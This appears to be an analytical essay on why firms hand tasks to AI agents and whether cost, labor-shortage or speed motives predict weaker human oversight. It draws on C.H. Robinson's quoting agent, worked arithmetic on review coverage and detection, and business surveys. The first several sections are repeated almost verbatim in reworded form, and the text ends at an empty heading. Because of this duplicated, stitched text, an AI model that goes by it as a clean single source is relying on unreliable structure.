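# Why firms hand control to AI systems, and whether their reasons predict weak oversight

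## What firms hand over and what oversight they keep

A firm hands over control when it lets an AI system carry out, check or decide something without a person approving each step. The system may be an AI agent, which can take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. Firms' reasons for handing over control include cutting costs, working faster, and covering for workers they cannot find or keep. Some human oversight usually remains, meaning that people still watch for the system's mistakes and can step in. Customers and regulators tend to hear why a firm automated long before they learn how well its reviewers work, so it would be useful to know whether the reason predicts how much oversight remains.

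C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges freight transport for other businesses, uses an AI agent to send price quotes. In 2024 it received over 11,000 emails on an average business day asking for the price to ship a truckload. Software already set the price, but before the agent was introduced, customers "had to wait for a human just to pass along a quote" (C.H. Robinson, 2024). C.H. Robinson (2026) describes the new routine in a slide presentation: the account team sets a pricing strategy, the customer emails a request, the agent emails back a price in about 32 seconds, and the account team gives feedback to refine the system. The routine doesn't include a step where a person approves the quote before it is sent.

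The clerk mostly passed prices along, so the firm did not quite abolish an approval. Still, someone who has to type out an absurdly low price for a long haul may notice that it looks wrong. No procedure lists this check, so it can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

### Doing, checking and deciding

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) splits delegation inside AI companies into doing the work, reviewing it, and making the decisions. The same split applies to a freight broker. Doing the work means writing the quote or filling in the form. Reviewing means checking the result for errors. Deciding covers both the general direction, such as what prices should aim for, and the authority to go ahead in a particular case.

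C.H. Robinson's agent answers emails. The account team still decides the pricing strategy, but software sets the individual prices, as it did before the agent was introduced. The slides show checking only afterwards, as feedback.

The same company divides the work differently in customs paperwork. According to *C.H. Robinson expands AI into ocean, air & customs* (Salivio, 2026), the company's agents sort more than four dozen types of document, extract the key data and look for missing items. This has cut processing time by 23%, and human customs brokers concentrate on validation and compliance. The firm has therefore handed over part of the processing and the first checks, while people keep the later checks. Its agents have also produced more than 80,000 ocean and air quotes, in two to three minutes each, where an air quote used to take a day and an ocean quote two or three days. A single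 firm can evidently keep quite different amounts of oversight in different tasks, so the task is a better unit of comparison than the firm.

### Approval, monitoring, audit and the power to stop

Human oversight takes four main forms:

- **Approval before an action.** Nothing happens until a person says yes.
- **Live monitoring.** The system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
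- **Later audit.** A person examines a record of what the system did, perhaps a sample of it, days or weeks afterwards.
- **Power to stop.** Someone can halt the system altogether, whatever it is doing.

The main difference among forms of oversight is whether work needs a person's approval to proceed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval requirement a "gate" and a chance to veto a "switch". If the reviewer is absent, work stops at a gate but continues under a switch, and people may not notice for a while. The term "gate" describes only where review happens in the process, so a mandatory sign-off is still a gate even when people sign carelessly.

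C.H. Robinson's slides label the account team's feedback "Human in the Loop". By Baum and Laux's definitions, the label is wrong and the feedback is an audit, because the quote goes out whether or not anyone looks at it, and feedback can only improve later quotes. They would also count the pricing strategy as "anticipatory" oversight, since people set limits before the system runs. One could equally call the strategy a part of the decision-making that the firm never handed over.

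Products often combine these forms of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer a yes-or-no confirmation and a mode that returns control to a person, who can change the details of the action before it runs.

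People seem to supervise many deployed agents fairly closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% run at most ten steps before intervention and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. These figures describe how firms arrange oversight but don't measure how many errors people catch.

### Coverage and detection rate

Formal oversight is the human checks that exist on paper: approvals, monitors, audits and stop controls. Effective oversight is the share of serious errors that those checks catch in time to matter. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

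How well oversight on paper works in practice depends on its coverage and its detection rate. Coverage is the share of a system's actions that a person reviews. The detection rate is the share of errors in those reviewed actions that the reviewer catches. If reviewers look at a random sample of actions, coverage multiplied by the detection rate gives the share of all errors that they catch.

A firm that reviews every action its AI agents take can let through more errors than a firm that reviews only a sample. In a hypothetical example, two firms each have agents that perform 1,000 actions containing 50 serious errors. The first firm has a person check every action and can truthfully write "a human reviews everything" in its filings, but its reviewers catch only 14% of the errors they see, so they catch 7 and let through 43. The second firm has people check a random 30% of actions, and they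 catch 80% of the errors they see. They see about 15 errors and catch 12, so about 38 of the 50 get through.

Few firms would sample actions at random if they could send the riskiest ones to a person. A good filter for risk catches far more errors than the multiplication suggests, though a bad one catches fewer. Timing also matters, because an auditor who finds a mispriced shipment after the truck has left has detected the error too late to stop it.

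A firm can measure review coverage from its logs. Detection is harder to measure because errors that everyone missed leave no record. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends periodically planting known faults among the real work and counting how many the reviewers find. It also suggests comparing how often people overrule the system with how often it errs, because a reviewer who never overrules a system known to make errors isn't really checking its work.

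Human reviewers can cover every action an agent proposes and still fail to detect many unsafe ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, 960 decisions in all. Coverage was 100% by design. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description detected 45% of the unsafe actions. Those who saw the pending action beside the user's original instructions and the earlier steps that led up to it detected about 76%, but they also denied slightly more of the harmless requests.

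I would not apply these percentages to a real office. Half of the proposals were unsafe, a far higher share than most reviewers will ever see, and the volunteers' jobs did not depend on the result.

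## What firms hand over and what oversight they keep

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. A firm hands over control when it lets an AI system carry out, check or decide something without a person approving each step. Firms do this to cut costs, work faster and cover for workers they cannot find or keep, among other reasons. They usually keep some human oversight, meaning that people still watch for the system's mistakes and can step in. Knowing whether a firm's reason predicts how much oversight it keeps would be useful, because customers and regulators tend to hear why a firm automated long before they learn how well its reviewers work.

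C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges freight transport for businesses, received over 11,000 emails on an average business day in 2024 asking for a truckload price. Software already set the price, but customers "had to wait for a human just to pass along a quote", as C.H. Robinson (2024) explained when it automated the replies. An AI agent now sends the quote. In the routine described in a slide presentation by C.H. Robinson (2026), the account team sets a pricing strategy, the customer emails a request, the agent emails back a price in about 32 seconds, and the account team gives feedback to refine the system. The routine has no step where a person approves the quote before the agent sends it.

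The clerk mostly passed prices along, so it would be a slight overstatement to say the firm abolished an approval. But someone who has to type out an absurdly low price for a long haul may notice that it looks wrong. No procedure lists this check, so a firm can lose it without anyone deciding to remove it.

### Doing, checking and deciding

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides delegation inside AI companies into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The split works for a freight broker too. Doing the work means writing the quote or filling in the form. Reviewing means checking the result for errors. Deciding includes setting the general direction, such as what prices should aim for, and approving action in a particular case.

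C.H. Robinson's agent answers the email. The account team still decides the pricing strategy, though software sets each price, as it did before the agent arrived. The only checking the slides show is feedback given afterwards.

The same company divides the work differently in customs paperwork. According to Salivio (2026), in *C.H. Robinson expands AI into ocean, air & customs*, its agents sort more than four dozen types of document, extract the key data and look for missing items, which has cut processing time by 23%. Human customs brokers concentrate on validation and compliance. The agents therefore do part of the work and the first checks, while people do the later checks. The company's agents have also produced more than 80,000 ocean and air quotes, each in two to three minutes. Air quotes used to take a day and ocean quotes two or three days. A firm can evidently keep different amounts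 of oversight in different tasks, so the task is a better unit of comparison than the firm.

### Approval, monitoring, audit and the power to stop

Human oversight takes four main forms:

- Approval before an action: nothing happens until a person says yes.
- Live monitoring: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Later audit: a person examines a record of what the system did, or a sample of it, perhaps weeks afterwards.
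- Power to stop: someone can halt the system altogether, whatever it is doing.

The main difference among forms of oversight is whether work needs someone's approval to proceed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval requirement a "gate" and a chance to veto a "switch". When the reviewer is absent, work stops at a gate but continues at a switch, and nobody may notice the absence for a while. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate even if people sign carelessly.

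C.H. Robinson labels the account team's feedback "Human in the Loop" in its slides. By Baum and Laux's definitions, the label is wrong and the feedback is an audit, because the quote goes out whether or not anyone looks at it and feedback can only improve later quotes. They would also count the pricing strategy as "anticipatory" oversight, since people set limits before the system runs. One could equally call it a part of the decision that the firm never handed over.

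Products often combine forms of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer both a simple confirmation and a mode that returns control to a person, who can change the details before the action goes ahead.

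People seem to supervise many deployed agents fairly closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% run at most ten steps before intervention and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. These figures don't measure how many errors people catch.

### Coverage and detection rate

Formal oversight means the human checks that exist on paper: approvals, monitors, audits and stop controls. Effective oversight is the share of serious errors that those checks catch in time to matter. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A firm can have many formal checks that catch few serious errors, and in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable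 oversight.

Coverage is the share of a system's actions that a person reviews. The detection rate is the share of errors in those actions that the reviewer catches. If the reviewed actions are a random sample, multiplying the two gives the share of all errors that reviewers catch.

A firm can truthfully write "a human reviews everything" in its filings and still let through more errors than a firm that reviews only a sample. In a hypothetical example, two firms' agents each perform 1,000 actions containing 50 serious errors. Reviewers at the first firm check every action but catch only 14% of the errors they see, or 7 of the 50. Reviewers at the second check a random 30% of the actions and catch 80% of the errors they see, or about 12 of 15. The first firm lets through 43 errors and the second about 38.

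Few firms would sample actions at random if they could send the riskiest ones to a person. With a good filter for risk, reviewers catch many more errors than the multiplication suggests, though with a bad one they catch fewer. Timing also matters, because an auditor who finds a mispriced shipment after the truck has left is too late to prevent the error.

A firm can tell from its logs how much of an AI system's work people review. It is harder to measure how many of the system's errors they catch, because errors that everyone missed leave no record. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known faults among the real work and counting how many the reviewers find. It also recommends comparing how often people overrule the system with how often it errs. If a system has a known error rate and a reviewer never overrules it, that person isn't really reviewing its work.

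People can miss many unsafe actions even when they review every one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made a total of 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Those who saw the pending action beside the user's original instructions and the agent's earlier steps approved 24%, but they also denied slightly more of the harmless requests. In a programming study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code and were usually confident in the work they got wrong.

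These percentages won't apply exactly in an office, because half of the proposals that Hossain and colleagues used were unsafe, a far higher share than most reviewers will see. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the experimental research more generally for relying on artificial checking tasks.

Reducing coverage does not automatically improve detection either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants ruled on every action, while others first wrote standing rules, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average. The participants who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, people had personally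 approved 133. The second imaginary firm would need time, evidence and good selection of cases to reach its 80%.

### Cost, labor and speed

Almost any handover saves some money and time, so the reasons for it are easy to confuse. The reason is cost when the firm could hire a worker but finds the worker too expensive. It is labor when the firm cannot find a worker, or when its workers quit, fail to turn up or go on strike. It is speed when a worker would be too slow at any wage.

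Considering what would weaken each motive helps to distinguish them. A firm that automated to cut costs would lose much of its motive if wages for the job halved. One that automated because it could not find dependable workers would lose its motive if enough of them applied at the going wage. A firm that wants speed would automate even if staff were plentiful and cost nothing, unless they also worked faster.

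C.H. Robinson mostly passes the speed test. According to Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026), employees could take up to 20 minutes to answer a request, and the agent takes 31 seconds. Higher pay would not make employees that fast. Delay is also expensive for customers. C.H. Robinson cites MIT research showing that shippers who come late to the market for one-off loads can pay 23% to 35% extra. But Fortune also reports that employees answered only about 60% of requests, while the agent answers all of them. More employees could have answered the other 40%, so that part of the gain has to do with the cost or supply of labor.

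The chief executive, Dave Bozeman, also gives a mixed account in McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption*, an interview from January 2026. He talks about speed, reports productivity gains of more than 40% since the end of 2022, and says the company has no performance target for head count. A firm's stated reason, given in an interview, survey or filing, may differ from its revealed reason, which its spending, staffing and timing suggest.

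### When review pays

A simple rule shows how each reason could bear on oversight. It is an illustration, and firms need not calculate anything of the sort. Human review of a decision pays when

e × d × L > c + v × t

The left side is the saving from review, where e is the error rate, d is the detection rate and L is the loss avoided per error caught. The right side is the cost of review, where c is the reviewer's cost per decision, v is the cost of a minute's delay and t is the number of minutes the review takes.

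In an invented example, 2% of freight quotes contain a costly error, a reviewer catches half of them, and each catch saves $200. Review therefore saves an average of $2 a quote. A reviewer who earns $40 an hour and spends one minute on each quote costs 67 cents. If the delay loses the firm no money, review saves about $1.33 a quote after the reviewer's wages.

Cost affects c. At $150 an hour, the same minute of review costs $2.50, which is more than the review is worth. Speed affects v. With the $40-an-hour reviewer, if each minute of delay loses $2 of business, the total is $2.67, which is again too much. A labor shortage can raise c, through overtime or agency fees, but it can also raise t, because a quote that arrives when nobody is on shift has to wait. Even at one cent a minute, a ten-hour wait costs $6. A stand-in who doesn't know the work may also lower d. But the workers a firm can't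 find are often not the ones who do the reviewing. A warehouse that can't hire pickers may have no trouble keeping a supervisor.

The rule also suggests that a firm's reason for handing over control may affect the form of oversight more than the total amount. An audit after the fact causes no delay, so v × t is zero. A firm in a hurry therefore has a motive to drop approvals but no particular motive to drop audits, while a firm that is saving on wages has a motive to cut back on both.

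Published models give much the same rule. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads figures from financial documents, and finds that review is better than immediate acceptance when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the figure is right and r is the chance that an error remains after review. Substituting e for 1 − q and e × (1 − d) for r gives e × d × L > c, which is the rule above when delay does no harm. *Queue & AI* (2026) also accounts for delay, because other work waits while the reviewer is busy. Its best policy is to skip review when the risk of error is below a certain level.

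Checking only part of a draft can also be worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written drafts, counting each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes and caught every error, so it saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. A single lookup caught 32% of the planted defects, so by the same arithmetic it saves time over no check once the error rate passes about 1.6%. Even so, the AI reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing.

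Better detection also takes time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the better display raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. With the invented freight figures, the extra 17 seconds are worthwhile if a minute of review costs less than about $4.40 in wages and delay combined. A longer review isn't always better, though. A third group, who got the same facts as a plain chronological log, took 39 seconds and approved 32.5% of the unsafe actions, but the study was too small to settle whether the log was worse.

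The rule leaves out losses from wrongly rejecting good work, and it uses an average loss, which is a poor guide when one error could ruin the company. It also counts only the firm's own losses. If a bad decision hurts a customer or bystander who cannot make the firm pay, L stays small and review looks like a waste of money, whatever the firm's reason for automating.

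## The reasons firms give in surveys

The largest set of answers about why American firms adopt AI comes from the Annual Business Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs with a federal statistics agency. The 2019 round collected data from over 300,000 firms on five technologies, including AI and robotics, as Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Automation and the Workforce*. Firms that used AI could tick any of six reasons for adopting it. These are the results for 2016–18, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Motivation for artificial intelligence technology adoption and utilization*:

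| Reason for adopting AI | All industries | Manufacturing | Transportation and warehousing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve quality or reliability of processes or methods | 49.4% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Upgrade outdated processes or methods | 37.1% | 47.5% | 34.6% |
| Automate tasks performed by labor | 27.6% | 38.3% | 18.1% |
| Expand the range of goods or services | 23.9% | 25.5% | 15.6% |
| Some other reason | 18.2% | 13.7% | 20.9% |
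| Adopt standards and accreditation | 11.8% | 13.1% | 15.0% |

The list of answers doesn't include cost, speed or a shortage of workers. The closest answer is automating tasks performed by labor, which a freight company could tick whether its clerks were expensive, slow or hard to find. It could instead tick "upgrade outdated processes" just as truthfully. So we can't tell from the low figure for transportation and warehousing whether those firms had enough drivers and pickers.

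The percentages for all industries add up to 168, so the average firm ticked about 1.7 reasons. The table doesn't show which reasons mattered most, and it predates ChatGPT by about four years.

In a later round of the same survey, covering 2020–22, process quality or reliability was again the top reason for adopting AI, at 45.8%, according to the Census Bureau. Among firms that adopted robotics, 50.8% wanted to automate tasks done by people, 43.6% wanted better processes and 41.8% wanted better goods or services. The differences among the three robotics figures were not statistically significant, so they don't establish that firms buy robots to replace people but AI to improve processes.

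### What finance chiefs rate highest

Ratings are more informative than ticked boxes because a firm can rate one reason above another. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They surveyed 734 financial executives, mostly through the CFO Survey, which Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run quarterly. The regular panel supplied 602 responses between November 11 and December 8, 2025, and a supplementary survey that ran until mid-January 2026 supplied the other 132.

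Executives whose firms had spent money on AI in the previous 12 months rated nine possible motives, from 0 for "not at all important" to 4 for "extremely important". The average scores are in the *Internet Appendix* to the same paper (2026), where a large firm is one with at least 500 employees:

| Motive for investing in AI | All firms | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving production efficiency | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
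| Improving labor productivity | 2.71 | 2.78 | 2.66 |
| Enhancing decision-making and management | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Reaching or serving customers more effectively | 2.36 | 2.51 | 2.29 |
| Developing or improving products and services | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.26 |
| Reducing labor costs | 2.01 | 2.30 | 1.86 |
| Developing workforce skills or adapting labor | 2.01 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| Reducing non-labor costs | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
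| Upgrading physical or digital capital | 1.69 | 1.98 | 1.55 |

Executives at both large and small firms rated efficiency well above cutting labor costs, which they considered moderately important on average. Large firms rated every motive higher than small firms did, and the gap was largest for labor costs, at 0.44 points. This may be because a company with 20 clerks in one department can employ fewer clerks if it automates a fifth of their work, while a company with one clerk would still need that person for the remaining work.

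The ranking depends a lot on how executives understood the answers. The questionnaire's examples of production efficiency, the top answer, were "improving speed of processes, automating or optimizing internal processes, logistics, or maintenance". That covers speed, but also almost any other reason to automate. Labor productivity meant more revenue or output per worker, which a firm can achieve by selling more or by employing fewer people. The listed motives did not include a shortage of workers, although executives could write in another motive.

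Buying AI is also different from handing control to it. The median small firm expected to spend only $12,500 on AI in 2026, and small firms expected to put 65% of their AI spending into subscriptions, services and training. An accountant who drafts a report with a chatbot still decides what goes into it. Most of the executives were probably thinking of tools like that, so their reasons may not apply to firms that let AI send quotes or place orders.

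### Where shortage was an answer

Labor shortage was the most common reason for adopting AI in a Japanese poll that listed it as an option. Takenaka reported the results for Reuters in July 2024. Nikkei Research surveyed 506 companies from July 3 to 12, and roughly 250 answered anonymously. Of these, 60% said they aimed to cope with a shortage of workers, 53% to cut labor costs and 36% to speed up research and development. Companies could choose several answers, and because the first two figures add up to 113%, at least 13% must have chosen both.

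Other evidence from Japan only partly supports this answer. An OECD report finds that Japanese employees are more likely to use AI at work if their company has a mild labor shortage. But only 16% of Japanese companies had deployed AI across their operations by August 2026, and about 60% used it only in some parts of the company, according to Allwork.Space's *Poll Finds Japan's AI Ambitions Outpace Corporate Adoption* (2026). One might expect wider deployment if the shortage were pushing firms as hard as the 2024 answers suggest. However, companies in the 2024 poll also complained of missing expertise, high capital costs and doubtful reliability, which could hold back even a firm that badly needs workers.

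Readers can also mistake the government's reasons for the firms'. In May 2026 Takenaka reported that a third of Japanese companies were using or considering AI-powered robots, and that the government expected such robots to help with the country's chronic labor shortage. The shortage is a good reason for the government to favor robots, but a carmaker might want them for a different reason.

Labor shortages look like a minor reason to automate in the United States. In June 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond surveyed firms in its region, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina. Tech.co's *Nearly Half of US Firms Hope to Reduce Staff By Using AI* reports that 19% of firms planned to automate tasks associated with hard-to-find positions over the next two years, while 46% planned to automate to reduce staff or labor costs. The 19% figure is a little surprising, because the abstract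 of the original report, *Automation and AI*, describes the tight labor market of the preceding years as a further incentive to automate.

Timing may explain part of it. Sonya Waddell notes in the Richmond Fed's *AI and Automation Adoption in the Fifth District and Beyond* (2024) that many more firms had trouble finding workers a year earlier. A firm that bought software during a shortage may give a different reason for it once applicants return. The 19% also doesn't separate firms that get no applicants from firms whose workers keep quitting.

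Germany would be a useful comparison with Japan because its workforce is also aging. In January 2026 the Bundesbank asked some 2,500 German firms about AI as part of *Firm Data on AI*, a four-country study by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026). The questions covered adoption, effects on jobs and productivity, and how much the executives used AI themselves, but not the firms' motives for using it.

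### The 45% that wanted fewer staff

The Richmond survey is also the source of a widely repeated figure. Bloomberg's *Nearly Half of Firms Using AI Say Goal Is to Cut Staffing* (2024) reported that 45% of firms using AI said they aimed to cut staffing, but Tech.co's headline described this as nearly half of all US firms.

The 45% figure covers automation in general, with or without AI. Waddell explains that the bank first asked whether firms had used software, equipment or other technology to automate tasks previously done by employees, and then asked whether any of it involved AI. The original report is Corcoran and Waddell, *Automation and AI*. *Firms and Artificial Intelligence* (Kosakow and Waddell, 2026) reports that about 46% of firms had automated something in the previous two years but only 16% of firms had used AI to do so, which means roughly two-thirds of the firms that automated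 did it without AI. The 45% is a share of the firms that automated, so it amounts to about 21% of all the firms surveyed, which were all in one region.

Tech.co reports that 85% of firms in the same survey wanted to enhance their "output speed or quality". This figure doesn't show how many wanted speed, because the answer combines speed with quality. The word "speed" may have come from the journalist, since Waddell describes the top answer as enhancing the "output or effectiveness of their operation".

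The national CFO Survey of June 2024 has a similar problem. About 450 executives responded, and nearly 60% of their companies had automated tasks in the previous year. Of those companies, 58% wanted better products, 49% more output, 47% lower labor costs and 33% a substitute for workers, according to the Richmond Fed's *U.S. Companies Ramp Up Automation and AI as Inflation Persists* (2024). Only 37% of the companies that had automated had used AI. Those that wanted a substitute for workers could have been replacing expensive workers or making up for absent ones.

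### What builders of agents say

People who build AI agents deal more directly with handing over control than finance chiefs who buy subscriptions do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of deployed agents, includes answers from 66 practitioners about why their organizations built them. Of these, 80% chose increased productivity and 72% chose fewer human task-hours, so at least 52% chose both. Only 12% chose risk mitigation. The survey ran from July 28 to October 29, 2025, and recruited through conferences, an online course and professional networks, so the respondents are mostly enthusiasts.

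Firms don't seem to adopt agents because they need responses within seconds. Of 53 builders who answered a question about how long the agent may take, 66% could tolerate minutes or longer, and 17% had set no limit. In 20 case studies, only 5 agents had to respond in real time, and some of the others processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

An agent that takes several minutes can still be much faster than a person. Teams in the case studies said their agents were ten times faster, and Pan and colleagues add that this speed is critical where there are staffing shortages. The teams also considered the running costs negligible compared with the cost of experts such as doctors and senior engineers. An agent that prepares insurance approvals for a clinic may therefore save money, cover for missing staff and shorten the wait, and "productivity" fairly describes all three.

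Some builders also explained why they preferred an agent to another solution. One of the answers they could choose was "improved performance or speed", which again combines speed with another reason.

Smaller companies give equally broad reasons. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026) surveyed over 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries for *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, and found that some were experimenting with agents. The firms' main motives for adopting digital tools were efficiency and growth, but the question wasn't specific to agents, and the sample wasn't representative.

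### Why the answers are hard to read

"Efficiency" can mean spending less on the same work or finishing it sooner. If C.H. Robinson's managers had to pick one reason for automating price quotes, they could honestly choose "efficiency", because the agent is faster than employees were and answers requests that employees never got to. That answer would reveal almost nothing about whether the company was short of time, money or people.

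"Reliability" is similarly ambiguous. A factory may want a process that produces fewer defects, or one that keeps running when many workers are out sick. Both count as improving the reliability of a process, so some firms that chose the most common answer in the Annual Business Survey may have had labor problems in mind, though there is no way to tell how many.

Firms also answer surveys for the company as a whole, although they automate different tasks for different reasons. If a broker automated quotes for speed and customs forms to save wages, the executive answering the survey has to combine the two reasons or answer about whichever project they discussed most recently.

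Executives may also avoid admitting that they want fewer staff. In the Japanese poll, a manager at a transportation company named "anxiety among employees over possible headcount reduction" as an obstacle to adopting AI (China Daily, 2024). Managers whose employees fear job cuts have a reason to cite efficiency instead of staff reductions.

I suspect that firms' reluctance to admit a labor-cost motive matters less in surveys than in press releases. When a survey listed labor costs as a reason, about half of firms chose it (45% in the Richmond region, 47% in the national survey of June 2024 and 53% in Japan). The Annual Business Survey didn't list it, which partly explains why its respondents seemed mainly interested in process quality. Some firms may still have held back in the other surveys, and those surveys covered different technologies and years.

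### What the same firms expect to happen to headcount

A firm's staffing plans are a partial check on its stated reasons. In the CFO Survey of late 2025, large firms expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, while small firms expected almost no change. Large firms had also rated labor costs higher than small firms did, so the plans are consistent with the stated reasons.

Baslandze and colleagues also compared firms that rated each motive very or extremely important with those that did not, adjusting for sector and the other motives. Firms that stressed cutting labor costs expected AI's effect on employment in 2026 to be 1.0 percentage point lower than other firms did. Those that stressed production efficiency expected it to be 0.6 points lower, and expected the share of routine clerical workers to fall by about 1.5 points more.

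So some of what executives call efficiency involves fewer people. Executives can still mean the word literally, since a faster process may need fewer clerks even if nobody set out to remove them. The link between motives and employment is also weak. Motives and sector together explained only 6% of the variation in expected employment, and neither motive had a clear relationship with the changes firms reported for 2025. With this many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance.

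Some executives who gave labor costs a middling score may still have had particular jobs in mind. In an open question about which roles AI had replaced or would replace, 44% of respondents described some replacement, 50% said there would be none and 6% were unsure. But a firm can replace a role without dismissing the person in it.

The job cuts firms expect are not a very good guide to the cuts they make. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in its region in August 2025, and Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reported very few layoffs due to AI. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) reported that 13% of service firms expected such layoffs within six months. About the same share had predicted layoffs in 2024, and very few had followed through, according to HR Dive.

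A year later, 4% of the service firms that used AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, and no manufacturers had, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The 13% forecast doesn't cover exactly the same period, but executives seem to overstate the layoffs they will make, which counts against the theory that they are hiding them.

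Layoff figures don't capture changes in hiring, though. About 15% of those service firms had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, and 13% had hired more. A company that wants a smaller wage bill can stop replacing people who leave. A company that wants more workers but can't find them will also report less hiring. If it automates 20 jobs that have been empty for a year, its headcount doesn't change, and it will look like a firm with no interest in replacing labor.

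The larger, four-country study by Yotzov and colleagues also doesn't show whether executives wanted to save wages or do the work faster. Nearly 6,000 executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years and raise productivity by 1.4%. More than 90% had seen no effect on employment so far. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives were evidently willing to tell a central bank about cuts that workers didn't expect.

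Firms' accounts can supplement the opinions they give in surveys. Acemoglu and colleagues found that firms which had adopted AI, robotics or the other technologies in the Annual Business Survey had higher labor productivity and lower labor shares (the share of the value they produced that went to workers). The same firms reported limited or ambiguous effects on employment. This pattern could arise because firms automated tasks and then grew, or because firms that had never relied much on labor were quicker to buy the technology.

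### What nobody asked

The surveys are good enough to show that most firms don't adopt AI only to cut staff. Saving on labor is a common motive and matters more at large firms, but it usually ranks below efficiency or quality. Scarce labor was the most common motive in Japan but ranked far below the leading motives in the Richmond region. The importance of speed is the least certain of the three, because surveys almost always combine it with another reason in a single answer option.

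Survey designers could easily ask executives a better question, such as whether their firm would still have automated a particular task if workers had been cheaper, easier to find or faster. The answers would separate cost, labor shortages and speed, which the single option "efficiency" lumps together. Executives might answer inaccurately, though, because people are not good at imagining what they would have done.

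The bigger omission is that neither the Annual Business Survey's list of reasons nor the CFO Survey's questionnaire connects a firm's motive to who checks the AI's work. Pan and colleagues collected data on both motives and human intervention, but report them separately in their main findings.

The Federal Reserve surveys contain little about checking AI's work, and what they do contain comes from firms that raised the subject themselves. One company told the New York Fed that it had automated its accounts payable and receivable with a human in the loop. A Virginia technology firm told the Richmond Fed that AI let it write software faster, and that it then needed "more humans to check and, test that code" (Ngo and Waddell, 2026, *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District*).

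## The case that cost-cutting weakens oversight

A firm that replaces clerks to save their wages still has to pay whoever checks the software's work. If a clerk costs $3 per freight quote and a reviewer costs 50 cents, review is 14% of the total. Replacing the clerk with an AI agent that costs 5 cents a quote raises that share to 91%, even though the reviewer's work and pay haven't changed. A manager told to make quotes cheaper then has little left to cut except review.

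Cutting a reviewer also saves wages the next month, while the errors the reviewer would have caught may take a year to surface, possibly in another department's budget. When the system works well, reviewers spend most of the day approving its output, which makes them look idle.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, presents an extreme version of this reasoning. Companies give managers discretion because circumstances change in ways no rule anticipates. That discretion is worth less where software can compute the best decision, and Fagan suggests that owners could hand even the big-picture monitoring to machines. Fagan uses this as a premise in a legal argument about who owns autonomous software, and accepts that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion.

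### How a better system loses its reviewer

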